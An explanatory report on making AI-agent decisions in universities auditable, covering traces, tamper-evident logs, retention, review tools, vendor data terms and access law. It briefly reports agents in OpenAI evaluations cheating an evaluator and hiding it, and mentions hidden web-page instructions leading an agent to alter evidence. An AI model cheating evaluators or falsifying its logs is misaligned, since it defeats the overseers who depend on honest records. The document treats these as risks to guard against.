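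OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines how software names and links its log entries, already gives engineers a common format for traces. Its conventions for generative AI and agents cover the type of step (a model call, a tool call or a whole agent run), the model requested and the model that answered, settings such as temperature, the amount of text processed, and errors. Every entry also includes the identifier of the step that started it. A reviewer can therefore see the order of events and the calls behind them, but not necessarily which document a later answer relied on.

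However, the conventions as they stood in 2025 made recording content optional and off by default, because it can be bulky and sensitive. This content includes the instructions, the messages to and from the model, and each tool's inputs and outputs. By default, a trace of the invented case would show that the agent ran a search and then called the model, but not what the syllabus contained or how many outcomes the model found. The conventions don't cover the university's rule or the officer's click, so the university would have to add them itself.

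### Two tests of records

In September 2026, Chernov tested how much a fuller record adds, using ten published policies for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. These policies determine which configurations may run, and each came with one acceptable and one unacceptable configuration. For each policy, the Brain API prototype received both configurations, chose one and wrote a decision artifact. Chernov compared the prototype with an ordinary checker, which receives a single configuration, admits or rejects it and logs the verdict.

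Chernov then tried to answer six questions that an auditor might ask from each record, without access to the software or the policies. The ordinary log and the artifact both showed whether the system had admitted the request and why it had rejected a configuration. Only the artifact showed which option the system had used, what else it had considered, whether an acceptable alternative existed, and whether somebody could derive the decision again from the record. Chernov re-derived ten out of ten decisions from the artifacts alone.

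The comparison is a useful illustration but a weak measurement. Chernov built the system, chose the questions and ran the test. The test used ten cases from a field where fixed rules settle everything and no language model is involved. Two of the questions are about alternatives, which the ordinary checker never receives and so could not log.

The perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because the questions were too easy. They could all be answered even though the prototype's artifact fully recorded only three of the seven things it was supposed to hold. It recorded three others in part and omitted the circumstances at the time. The re-derivation has a similar weakness, because it takes the recorded findings as given. Anyone could re-derive the invented refusal from "six outcomes found, seven required", even though the agent had read the wrong syllabus. A reviewer needs the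 syllabus itself to discover that error.

The other test concerns education directly. In *Audits for Trust* (2025), Fernsel, Kalff and Simbeck examined a feature that predicts which students are likely to drop out of a course. The feature is part of Moodle, a widely used open-source learning platform. They collected seven claims about it, mainly from Moodle's documentation, and asked whether an outside auditor could find enough evidence to check each one. They did not audit the predictions.

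An auditor could effectively check three of the seven claims. One was that Moodle labels the predictions as AI-generated, which the evidence contradicted. Another was that those affected can decide whether to use the feature, which seemed to be true of teachers and administrators but not of students. The third was compliance with the GDPR, although checking it would require analysing the source code. An auditor could not verify the other four, which matter most to a student whom the software has flagged. These were that the predictions are accurate enough for real use, that the two measures of student engagement behind them are valid, that the feature reduces dropout, and that it works equally well for students from different locations and financial backgrounds.

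Fernsel and colleagues mainly blame thin documentation. Moodle's evaluation mode trains a model on part of the data from finished courses and tests it on the rest. It reports a few summary figures but does not keep the individual predictions, so nobody can check the figures or break them down by group. Outsiders who want to repeat the evaluation have no public test data to use.

Moodle's records of individual predictions are better. A live installation shows which students the model flagged, the value of each indicator, and which indicators had the most influence. A reviewer might therefore learn a lot about how a student came to be flagged without being able to tell whether such flags are reliable. The same could happen with the transfer agent, so its provider should keep case-by-case test results for every version, alongside the record of each decision.

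The study covers one feature of one version of Moodle, and the researchers set their own standard for sufficient evidence. They judged at least one claim uncheckable partly because auditors would have difficulty accessing a live system. A regulator with the power to demand access might be able to check more than three of the seven claims.

### Protecting the record from changes

Even a complete record is open to doubt if the university or the provider could have edited it after the appeal arrived. Panels and courts regularly rely on ordinary office records and weigh them against other evidence. The Help Net Security article, whose author is developing a tool for signing logs, therefore goes too far in claiming that a log someone could silently alter has no evidential value. But a student who disputes a refusal has good reason to ask for more than the university's word, and a hash chain is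 an easy way to provide it.

In a hash chain, the code for each entry depends on the entry itself and on the code before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry number i, hᵢ is its code, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining the two pieces end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀. Because each code feeds into the next, changing one entry alters every code after it.

A simplified version with small numbers shows the effect. The code starts at zero, and each entry is turned into a number. For each entry, we multiply the previous code by 31, add the entry's number, and keep the last three digits. Suppose somebody later changes the count of outcomes from six to seven.

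| Entry | Number | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieves the 2023 syllabus | 2023 | 023 | 023 |
| Agent counts six outcomes | 6 (changed to 7) | 719 | 720 |
| Officer confirms the refusal | 1 | 290 | 321 |

If the editor changes the count but leaves the stored codes alone, the second code no longer matches its entry. A more careful editor would also recalculate the later codes, and the log would look consistent but end in 321 instead of 290. The chain therefore exposes this kind of edit only if somebody else has a copy of the original final code. The university could give the student a copy at almost no cost by printing it in the refusal letter. With three-digit codes, a forger could soon find a false entry that produces the same code. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose codes have 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to find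 a matching false entry for those.

Help Net Security recommends digitally signing each log entry with a key that the agent does not hold, and storing the signed entries where the agent cannot reach them. If the agent wrote its own log, the entries would be model output and could contain mistakes. It might report that it compared ten outcomes when it had compared eight. The agent may also have been misled, for instance by hidden instructions on a web page, and with write access it could then change the evidence.

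Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an incident between May and July 2026 in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Nothing suggests that a transfer-credit agent would do the same, but the precaution takes little effort.

The better arrangement is for ordinary software to carry out the agent's requests and log them as they pass through. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes such a layer, called an agent mesh. It sits between the agents and the tools, data and people they deal with, checks the interactions that matter against the application's rules, and produces the audit entries itself. In the invented case, it would log the search and the page that came back, regardless of what the agent later wrote about them. It could not log a step that bypassed it, so the provider has to make sure the agent has no other route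 to the outside world.

### How long to keep it

Six months can pass long before an outside body asks a university for its records. Suppose a student in England appeals one month after a decision and the university takes three months to deal with the appeal. The OIA accepts complaints for up to 12 months after the university's final letter, so its first request for records could arrive 16 months after the decision. The AI Act is not part of English law, but the delay would be similar wherever an outside body steps in only after the university has finished its own process.

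A student who loses a credit on entry may not feel the effect until three or four years later, when they are one course short of graduating. ABET reviews programmes up to six years apart, and the Higher Learning Commission reaffirms a college's accreditation every ten years. Assuming a steady flow of requests, a college that deleted its logs after six months could show a reviewer the records behind only a twentieth of its refusals from a ten-year period.

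The Act allows a university to keep logs for longer. Article 26(6) requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" and sets six months only as the minimum. Six months is hard to defend as appropriate when students can contest the decision for more than a year. But the requirement is subject to data protection law, and the GDPR forbids organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. A trace contains a student's name, grades and perhaps a scanned transcript with details unrelated to the disputed course.

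The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so how long a university can keep the data depends largely on why it is keeping it. A university can reasonably keep the full record until the last deadline for a complaint has passed, because the record exists partly to make that complaint possible. Keeping every student's trace for ten years in case an accreditor asks would be much harder to justify. A sensible compromise would be to delete the transcript and the full model text after the last complaint deadline, and to keep the refusal, the rule and the list of missing outcomes until the student graduates or leaves.

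Deletion must not break the hash chain, however. If the university keeps personal data in a separate file and puts only the file's hash in the log, it can delete the file without changing any log entry. Hashing alone does not protect something short, such as a grade, because anyone could hash every possible grade and see which one matches. The software should therefore add a long random number to the grade before hashing it, and the university should delete that number together with the grade.

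Accreditors could ease the conflict by drawing their samples every year instead of once per cycle. If an accreditor picked 60 refusals each autumn, the college would have to keep the full records of those 60 until the next review and could delete the rest on the normal schedule. Over ten years the college would keep 600 students' full records, which is far easier to justify than keeping everyone's.

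## The volume of agent logs and how reviewers can search them

Storing these records is cheap, but reading them takes a great deal of time. Suppose the university in the invented case decides 20,000 transfer-credit requests a year. Its agent calls the language model 30 times per request, perhaps because it compares each learning outcome separately and repeats some searches. Each call involves 8,000 tokens, counting both what the model receives and what it writes. A token is the unit in which a model processes text, roughly four characters or three quarters of an English word. The year's total is

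20,000 × 30 × 8,000 = 4.8 billion tokens.

This is about 19 gigabytes of text, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. But the log for a single decision is 240,000 tokens, or 180,000 words, which would take a person 12 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading the logs for every decision would take 240,000 hours a year, the work of about 150 full-time staff.

### Repeated text

Most of that time would go on text the reader had already seen. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent's software typically sends it the instructions and the whole history of the task every time. If the instructions take up F tokens and each step adds d more, call number k contains F + kd tokens. Over n calls, the log holds

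nF + dn(n + 1)/2

tokens, but only F + nd of them are new. With 1,800 tokens of instructions and 400 per step, 30 calls produce the 240,000 tokens assumed above, of which only 13,800 are distinct. Removing the duplicates would therefore cut the reading from 12 hours to about 41 minutes per decision. The whole year would still keep nearly nine people busy full time.

The total amount of text grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, so an agent that made 20 calls instead of 30 would produce about half as much.

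The software should remove duplicates only from the copy that people read. The stored record should still let a reviewer rebuild the exact text of each call. The reading copy should mark any place where the agent shortened its own history between calls.

Published traces suggest that these assumptions are reasonable. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) released *TRAIL*, a set of 148 annotated traces of agents that searched the web or fixed software, with about 13 log entries each. According to Patronus AI's *Introducing TRAIL*, the traces average more than 200,000 tokens, and the longest has 6 million. The average trace therefore has about 15,000 tokens per entry, well above the 8,000 assumed here.

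Records that list each step only once are much shorter. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) had models read 1,140 failed runs that averaged 156 steps. Reading them took about 52,000 tokens per run, or roughly 340 per step, which is close to the assumed 400. Thirty calls may be a little high for office work, since Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) report a median of 20 tool calls for a personal-assistant agent in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*. Coding agents can take far more steps. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) examined one set of runs that averaged 119.7 steps.

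Patronus AI's annotators spent 110 minutes on each trace, including time to label errors. At 250 words a minute, they would have read fewer than 30,000 of a trace's roughly 150,000 words, so they must have skipped or skimmed most of it. A careful reviewer might need an hour or two per decision, which is manageable for one appeal but not for 20,000 decisions.

### Filters and summaries

The quickest way to reduce the reading is to filter the logs for certain events with ordinary software. In the invented case, a panel that had found one outdated syllabus could search for every refusal in which the syllabus was older than the course, and have a list of the other affected students within seconds. This works only if the provider saved the syllabus date as a separate field, and a filter finds only what reviewers think to search for.

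Filtering the logs for error messages, the most obvious approach, would miss many failures. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied "silent" failures, in which an agent stops before finishing the task, raises no error and still answers fluently. Miscounting a learning outcome would not raise an error either.

A language model can also summarise each trace, but an accurate summary may still omit the one detail that matters, such as the date of the syllabus in the invented case. Summaries are safer as an index to the full record. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer science students used factual summaries written by a model to navigate the long traces they were annotating, but they had to support each judgement with evidence from the original trace.

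### Sampling

An accreditor does not have to read every decision. The calculation for the sample of 60 refusal letters works for any error rate and sample size. If a share p of all decisions contains an error, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose 0.5 percent of decisions contain an error, and the accreditor wants a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the accreditor reads n decisions, the chance of finding no errors is 0.995ⁿ, which must be no more than 0.05. So n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.995, or 597.6, and the accreditor has to read 598 decisions. The table gives the figures for other error rates, assuming 41 minutes per decision.

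| Share of decisions with an error | Errors among 20,000 decisions | Decisions to read for a 95% chance of finding one | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 59 | 41 |
| 1% | 200 | 299 | 206 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 598 | 413 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 2,995 | 2,067 |

At an error rate of 0.5 percent, a sample of 60 would have only a 26 percent chance of including a single case.

If the accreditor reads 598 decisions and finds nothing wrong, it can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.5 percent. But a rate just under that would still mean nearly 100 wrong decisions a year. The formula also assumes that the reader recognises every error. A reader who catches only four in five errors would have to read 748 decisions to have the same chance of finding one.

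Random samples can also miss errors that affect a small group. If the agent mishandled every request from a community college that sent 40 students a year, the sample of 598 would have about a 30 percent chance of including none of them. The accreditor could reduce this risk by sampling some decisions from each sending college.

Sampling is of little use to a student who appeals. The sample has only a 3 percent chance of including their case, and a low error rate across the university does not show that their own refusal was right. The appeal panel has to examine that student's trace, but this is only one trace, and the student can often say which part of the decision to look at first.

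### Tools that search traces

A newer option is an AI tool that searches a trace for the passages that bear on a question. Sanayei and colleagues built one called Sauron, mostly at Scale AI. The full trace stays outside the model's input, and the model searches it with queries that each return a limited amount of text. It starts with broad queries to find the relevant entries, then uses narrower ones to fetch a particular value or passage. It then proposes a claim and gives the location of the evidence.

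A separate checker then fetches the source from that location and rejects the claim if the source does not support it. Software compares exact values mechanically. For claims that need interpretation, the checker uses a model call that receives only the claim and the cited passage. Each verdict comes with a receipt listing the evidence.

In one example, a user asked an agent to track a month's spending and update a report, and the agent replied only that it had done so. Sauron found that the saved report listed $1,147 in Amazon purchases, while the account data the agent had retrieved showed $1,832.48. A reviewer of the invented refusal could similarly ask whether the syllabus was from the year the student took the course. The receipt would be more useful than the answer, because the reviewer could open the two entries and check the dates in a minute.

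Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 personal-assistant runs, for which people had judged whether the agent met 2,586 requirements. Using the model GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron found 97 percent of the requirements people had marked unmet, and people agreed with 94 percent of those it reported. Nearly three quarters of the 65 disagreements arose because Sauron applied a requirement more strictly than people did, so reviewers would need to word their questions carefully. The test cost about $3 per run, so checking 20,000 runs of similar length would cost about $60,000.

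In another test, the researchers inserted faults into some runs and compared them with clean versions. Sauron flagged 97 percent of the faulty runs and 2 percent of the clean ones. If it did as well on 20,000 transfer decisions of which 100 were wrong, it would flag 97 wrong decisions and 398 sound ones, so only about one flag in five would be right. Still, a reviewer who read all 495 flagged decisions would find 97 errors, compared with two or three in 495 decisions chosen at random.

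Naagarajan and Streif similarly conclude that the monitors they tested should rank runs for human review rather than replace it, because precision is low when failures are rare.

Real errors may be harder to detect than inserted ones, and all of Sauron's personal-assistant runs came from one agent. An accreditor would still need a random sample to estimate the error rate, because flagged decisions are not typical of the rest and the tool may consistently miss some kinds of error.

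### How well AI finds the faulty step

Finding where a failed run went wrong is harder without a specific requirement to check. In 2025, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced the Who&When benchmark, on which the best method identified the faulty step in only 14.2 percent of runs. The best model Deshpande and colleagues tested on TRAIL, which requires both the location and the type of each error, scored 11 percent.

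Both results are now out of date. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, the Who&When question directly. The models identified the exact step in 43 to 52 percent of short runs (9 steps on average) and 25 to 39 percent of longer ones (29 steps on average). Luo and colleagues reached 46.2 percent over the whole benchmark with Claude Sonnet 5.5. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reached 52.7 percent with a method that maps which later steps relied on each earlier one. Its answer was within three steps of the right one in 71.7 percent of runs, which could at least help a reviewer decide where to start reading.

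Scores vary widely between benchmarks. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to pick out the faulty step and tested it on inserted and natural failures.

| Benchmark | Type of failure | Average length | Exact step found (2026) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | Inserted | 7.5 steps | 90.9% | Duan and colleagues |
| Who&When | Natural | 22 steps | 52.7% | Deng and colleagues |
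| TraceElephant | Natural | 27 steps | 27.1% | Duan and colleagues |
| LongRCA Bench | Natural | 156 steps | 24.1% | Zhang and colleagues |

The 90.9 percent figure is a poor guide to real cases. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro because performance on them is "nearly saturated", but *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that many of the inserted errors are easy to spot from clues in the trace. In two of the systems, a simple classifier that read each step's reasoning in isolation identified the step with the inserted error in 95 to 100 percent of runs. In one of these systems, the recorded reasoning almost always stopped right after the inserted error. Real traces are unlikely to contain such clues.

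Scores on long runs are low partly because the question is hard even for people. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators judged the same run independently, they chose the same step in only 40.3 percent of pairs, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1 percent. The best method's 24.1 percent therefore looks better when compared with human performance instead of a perfect score.

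Sometimes there is no single faulty step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures and found that only 66 contained a step after which success was impossible. In the others, the agent stopped while it could still have reached the goal. An appeal panel may therefore do better to ask whether the agent used the right syllabus than where the decision went wrong.

Tools also seem to do better when they read a trace in smaller pieces. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, had GPT-5.4 judge log entries separately and also assess the agent's overall behaviour. On TRAIL's web-search runs, 61.6 percent of the errors it reported matched the human annotations in both location and type, compared with 14.6 percent when the same model read each trace whole. The researchers work for Deepchecks, which developed the method. Luo and colleagues found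 a smaller improvement on LongRCA, where selecting and reorganising the relevant steps raised accuracy from 19.3 to 23.6 percent and cut the text by more than half.

Sauron's results on TRAIL measure the share of annotated errors that the tool found, so they are not directly comparable with Deepchecks'. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron correctly identified the location and type of 44 percent of errors in the web-search runs but only 10 percent in the software runs. It would be risky to treat a clean report from such a tool as proof that a long trace contains no errors.

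### Accreditors' limits on AI tools

Some accreditors restrict how their reviewers may use AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Accreditation*, a December 2024 guideline from the Southern Association of Colleges and Schools Commission on Colleges (SACSCOC), bars evaluators from uploading an institution's material to AI tools that would expose it to unauthorised people outside the review. The guideline warns that external platforms may have weak security and may train their models on uploaded files. A model used worldwide could then absorb private information and, in rare cases, might reproduce it word for word.

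CAHME, which accredits programmes in healthcare management, has a stricter policy, the *Site Visitor Policy for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Site visitors may use ChatGPT, Claude or Duck.ai to polish their own writing if they turn off settings such as model training and memory, but even then they may not upload, paste or summarise any programme material. CAHME's reasons include the confidentiality of programmes, institutions' restrictions on the use of their data, and the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, the American law on student records.

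A secure in-house tool could address most of these confidentiality concerns. The accreditor would have to ensure that nobody outside the review could see the material and that no company could train a model on it. SACSCOC seems to accept such a tool for its own staff, who may not use external AI tools on institutions' material until they have "a secure and locked A.I. platform".

Other accreditors already allow such tools or appear to be considering them. The New England Commission of Higher Education's *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Accreditation Process*, which is undated and appears to be a draft, would let peer reviewers use AI systems that the commission has licensed. The *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Accreditation Process* (2026) from HAHE, Greece's accreditor, lets review panels use AI on documents if they disclose it, but forbids anyone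 to enter confidential or personal data "without explicit safeguards".

Better security would not address the concern that AI might replace the reviewer's judgement. CAHME also forbids site visitors to use AI to summarise or weigh evidence or identify compliance gaps, even with secure tools. SACSCOC warns that reviewers' use of AI could lower the quality of a review. An AI tool that only finds the date of a syllabus and leaves the reviewer to read it is much closer to an ordinary search. CAHME's current wording would probably still rule it out, but a filter that uses no AI would avoid the problem.

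Alternatively, the university could run the search on its own system, so that no trace leaves it. The evaluator would choose the sample, write the questions and personally open the entries the tool cited. Since the university would control the tool, the evaluator should also read a few randomly chosen traces in full to check whether the search missed anything.

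## Who holds the records and who may see them

A university can run such a search on its own system only if it has the trace. In the invented transfer case, the trace is on the software provider's servers, and the model developer may have its own copy of the model's inputs and outputs. An appeal panel would have to ask the university, which would have to ask the provider, which might have to ask the developer. Each request depends on a different contract or law, and some of the records expire within weeks.

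### What a university can demand from its provider

How long a provider keeps traces usually depends on the contract. The AI Act will set a minimum of six months for high-risk systems, but if an American university's contract doesn't mention traces, the provider can generally delete them when it likes.

The GDPR gives European universities some help. A provider that handles student data on a university's behalf is a processor, and Article 28 requires their contract to let the university audit the provider. The provider must also impose the same data protection obligations on any subcontractor that handles the data, which will often include the model developer. However, the audit is meant to check data protection, so the provider could object if the university used it to ask why the agent counted only six outcomes.

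A request from the student may work better. Article 28 also requires the provider to help the university respond to people who exercise their data rights, including the right to information about the logic of a solely automated decision. The university would struggle to explain that logic accurately without the trace.

Under Article 25(4) of the AI Act, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The university is not a party to this agreement and may never see it. But if the university puts its own name on a high-risk product, or adapts a general-purpose chatbot to mark exams, Article 25(1) makes it the provider. It would then have the provider's duties and need its own agreement with the developer.

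Purchasing checklists are of limited use here. Syed (2026), in *TEAS*, points out that a checklist from the education technology consortium 1EdTech advises institutions to ask vendors about data privacy and bias controls but offers no method for checking the answers. Syed runs an education software company and is proposing his own standard, but the criticism is fair. It also applies to traces, because a provider can truthfully say that it keeps full logs without being obliged to hand them over.

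Before signing a contract, a university should test the provider by requesting an export of the whole trace and timing how long it takes. The contract could then require the provider to stop deleting records as soon as a complaint is made and to export the trace within, say, ten days. It should also name the bodies that may see the trace, because an ordinary confidentiality clause might otherwise prevent the university from showing it to an accreditor. A small college may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, but several colleges that buy the same product could negotiate together.

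### What model developers keep

The developer's copy is likely to be deleted first, usually after 30 days. Developers keep prompts (the text sent to the model) and responses mainly to detect misuse. The table gives the main terms as of late 2026, according to OpenAI, Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

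| Service | What the company keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default terms | Monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI, agents service | The agent's stored state | Until the customer deletes it |
| Anthropic, most powerful models | Prompts and responses | 30 days |
| Anthropic, content flagged as misuse | Prompts and responses; safety scores | Up to 2 years; up to 7 years |
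| Anthropic, managed agents | Transcripts of each session | Until the customer deletes them |
| Google Cloud, most of Google's own models | Prompts flagged as suspicious; none by default for customers with a master agreement | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, leading OpenAI and Anthropic models | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |

For its less powerful models, Anthropic promises on one page to delete conversation content within 30 days and says on the other that it keeps none by default. In either case, a copy may not be available. The 30-day rule for the most powerful models took effect in June 2026 and, according to Anthropic, applies on every platform that offers them.

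If the invented student appeals a month after the refusal, the developer will delete its copy at about the time the appeal arrives. The developer would keep the copy for two years if its misuse filters flagged the request, but they are unlikely to flag a harmless request about a statistics course.

Privacy settings can remove even the 30-day copy. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer approved customers zero data retention, which means they do not store prompts or responses after answering, except in a few cases such as flagged content. A provider that wants OpenAI to store its data in Europe must first have one of several special arrangements, and the two main ones keep prompts and responses out of the monitoring logs. A provider that acts to protect European students' privacy may therefore leave less evidence with the developer than one that keeps the default settings.

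Developers have also begun to move this storage to their customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews automated misuse checks on content that stays on infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar option, in which the data stays in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. This could help reviewers, because a company under contract with the university would hold the records. But the checks need only a rolling window of recent traffic, so that company would still have to choose to keep the data longer.

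The provider can also save everything itself, but it may need to turn this on. Google's platform can write requests and responses to a database table for the customer, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists this feature as off by default.

Universities have better access to records when they buy a chatbot directly. OpenAI gives its Enterprise and Edu customers access to logs and metadata from their own ChatGPT workspace. If a lecturer marked essays in that workspace, the university could look for the record itself, but it would have no such access to a lecturer's personal account.

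None of these terms gives a student or an appeal panel a right to the developer's copy, and developers may withhold a model's full reasoning even from paying customers.

### Secret formulas and the Houston case

Providers have serious reasons for keeping their methods secret. A competitor could copy a scoring formula that may have taken years to develop, and students who knew exactly which features raised a mark could tailor their writing to the software. Traces can also reveal security weaknesses or another person's data. These are good reasons not to publish a method, but they are weaker reasons not to show it in confidence to a single expert, and weaker still for withholding the trace of one decision, which usually reveals far less than the formula does.

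In May 2017 a federal court in Texas considered *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*. The district had rated teachers partly on scores from EVAAS, a statistical system that estimates how much a teacher adds to pupils' test results, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS, the company behind EVAAS, treated its formulas and software as trade secrets and did not disclose them to the teachers or even the district.

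The district admitted that it did not check the scores or pay anyone else to check them. It also conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores with the information they had. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher would get.

Errors were also hard to correct because the scores were interdependent. Correcting one person's score would have meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed everyone else's.

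The court rejected most of the teachers' claims but allowed a trial on whether the district had denied them due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before a public body takes away something like a job. It did not order SAS to reveal anything. It reasoned that if a public employer makes high-stakes decisions with a secret formula, and the secrecy prevents a fair challenge, the remedy is to strike down the policy and let the formula stay secret. The district settled in October 2017, before the trial. It agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of such scores while the scores remained unverifiable, and paid $237,000 towards the teachers' legal costs.

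Under the Houston ruling, an institution that buys secret software could lose the use of it. In the Austrian credit case, the EU's Court of Justice instead left it to an authority or court to examine the disputed secret. The Houston approach may have more effect on purchasing, because it gives a university a strong reason to ask for access before it signs. But the ruling's reach is narrow, since a trial court's decision does not bind other courts and private universities do not owe constitutional due process. A student who has lost three credits may also find it hard to show an interest comparable to a teacher's interest in keeping a job, and American courts tend to defer to academic decisions.

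### What EU authorities can obtain

The market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act against providers and deployers, doesn't have to rely on the university's contract. Its powers will matter in education mainly from December 2027, when the duties for high-risk systems begin to apply there.

Article 74(12) entitles this authority to full access, including remote access, to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system, as far as the authority's task requires. If the transfer agent counts as high-risk, this should include the provider's test results. Access to training data is less certain, because the provider may not have trained any model itself, and the language model's developer holds the text used to train it.

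Article 74(13) lets the authority see the source code only if the code is necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and tests and audits based on the provider's data and documentation have proved insufficient. At St George's, the code would have settled the matter. If an agent is built on a language model, its code might show how the software applied the seven-outcome rule, but it could not show why the model found six outcomes.

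Neither paragraph mentions logs, but the authority can get them under Article 21, which requires providers to give access to automatically generated logs under their control. As Osborne Clarke's text shows, Article 22 extends this duty to the EU representative of a provider based outside the EU, and Article 26(12) requires deployers to cooperate.

Under Article 75(1), as amended in July 2026, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has sole competence to supervise a provider whose system runs on its own model or on one from another company in the same group. The exceptions include critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, but not education. If Google sold a marking tool built on its Gemini model, the AI Office would supervise Google, while the national authority would remain responsible for the university that used the tool, so a disputed mark could involve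 both authorities.

The AI Office can order such a provider to explain its system and to preserve any data the Office considers necessary. A preservation order could stop the provider from deleting records after 30 days, but it would not recover records already deleted. A national authority that suspects an infringement can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office then has up to four months to reply.

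In the invented case, the provider and the developer are separate companies, so the national authority would investigate the agent. If the authority could not finish because it lacked information about the language model, despite all appropriate efforts to get it, it could ask the AI Office to enforce access under Article 75(3). The AI Office would then have to pass on whatever it considered relevant within 30 days. This could work well for lasting facts, such as which model versions the developer offered in a particular week, but it is too slow for the text of one refusal. Even if the authority applied on the day of the refusal, the developer's copy might be gone by the time the AI Office answered.

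Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights request documentation through the market surveillance authority. The original article gave them their own power to request it. The market surveillance authority must give them access and, where necessary, obtain the material from the provider or deployer without undue delay. These bodies keep any powers they have under other laws. A single point of contact may spare providers duplicate requests, but it adds a step for equality bodies and makes them dependent on another office's workload.

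These articles give accreditors no powers. Article 77 covers public bodies that supervise or enforce EU law on fundamental rights, which accreditors do not do, even when they are public authorities. Their leverage is the threat of withdrawing accreditation, which works on universities but not on software providers or model developers.

### Student records in the United States

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally forbids American colleges that receive federal education funds from disclosing a student's records without consent. Its regulations make exceptions for some reviewers. One of these, 34 CFR 99.31(a)(7), lets a college disclose records to an accrediting organisation for its accrediting functions. A college can therefore give an accreditor the records behind 60 refusals for that purpose without getting each student's consent.

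Another exception, in 99.31(a)(3) and 99.35, lets representatives of certain federal officials and of state and local education authorities see records. They may use the records to audit or evaluate education programmes that the federal government or a state supports, or to enforce federal requirements for those programmes. A state authority can appoint an outside firm as its representative through a written agreement. Recipients must protect the records and destroy the personal information once they no longer need it for the audit. This protects students but could make it harder to re-examine the audit's findings years later.

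Both exceptions permit disclosure but do not require it, so a college that refuses an accreditor's request does not violate FERPA, whatever the accreditor may do in response. The exceptions cover only education records, which are records that directly relate to a student and that a college, or somebody acting for it, maintains. A reviewer might also need the agent's instructions, the history of model versions and the provider's test results. These are about the product, so FERPA neither protects them nor gives anybody access to them.

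A trace of one student's case is probably an education record, even if it is stored on the provider's servers, but the provider could dispute this. In *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), the Supreme Court suggested that to "maintain" a record means something like keeping it in a records room or a permanent secure database, so a log that the provider deletes after a few weeks may not qualify.

The student is in a stronger position than the accreditor in one respect, because colleges must let students inspect their education records within 45 days of a request and may not destroy the records while the request is pending. If the trace counts as an education record, a student who asked for it on the day the refusal arrived could require the college to stop its provider from deleting it.

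However, FERPA gives these rights only to people who are attending the college or have attended it. Under the federal rule due in July 2027, colleges will usually decide on transfer credit before the student attends. An applicant who went elsewhere because the college refused credit would have no right under FERPA to see how it reached that decision.

### A British and an Australian ombudsman

In England and Wales, the OIA can require records only from universities and other members of its scheme. The Higher Education Act 2004 obliges universities to follow the scheme's rules, which include supplying the information the OIA needs for a review. The software provider is not a member, so the OIA would have to put its questions to the university, which could pass on only what its contract with the provider let it obtain.

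Australia's National Student Ombudsman, which opened in February 2025 within the office of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, has stronger powers. Section 9 of the Ombudsman Act 1976 allows it to serve a written notice on a person it has reason to believe can supply relevant information or documents, and refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence. The wording is broad enough to include a software provider, although a notice would be hard to enforce against a model developer in California.

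The Australian ombudsman, like the OIA, does not review academic judgement, so its power over third parties would help only with questions of fact, such as which syllabus an agent had read.

### The missing data in the DUO case

A reviewer with access to every company's records may still be unable to test for discrimination, because the test requires knowing which group each student belongs to. The organisation that made the decisions may never have recorded this.

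The Dutch student-finance agency DUO pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a points formula to help choose whom to check for false claims. It scored more than 350,000 students. Students scored higher if they were younger, in vocational education or registered close to their parents' address, as Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues explain in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025). Staff then picked students from the resulting list to investigate, often with a home visit.

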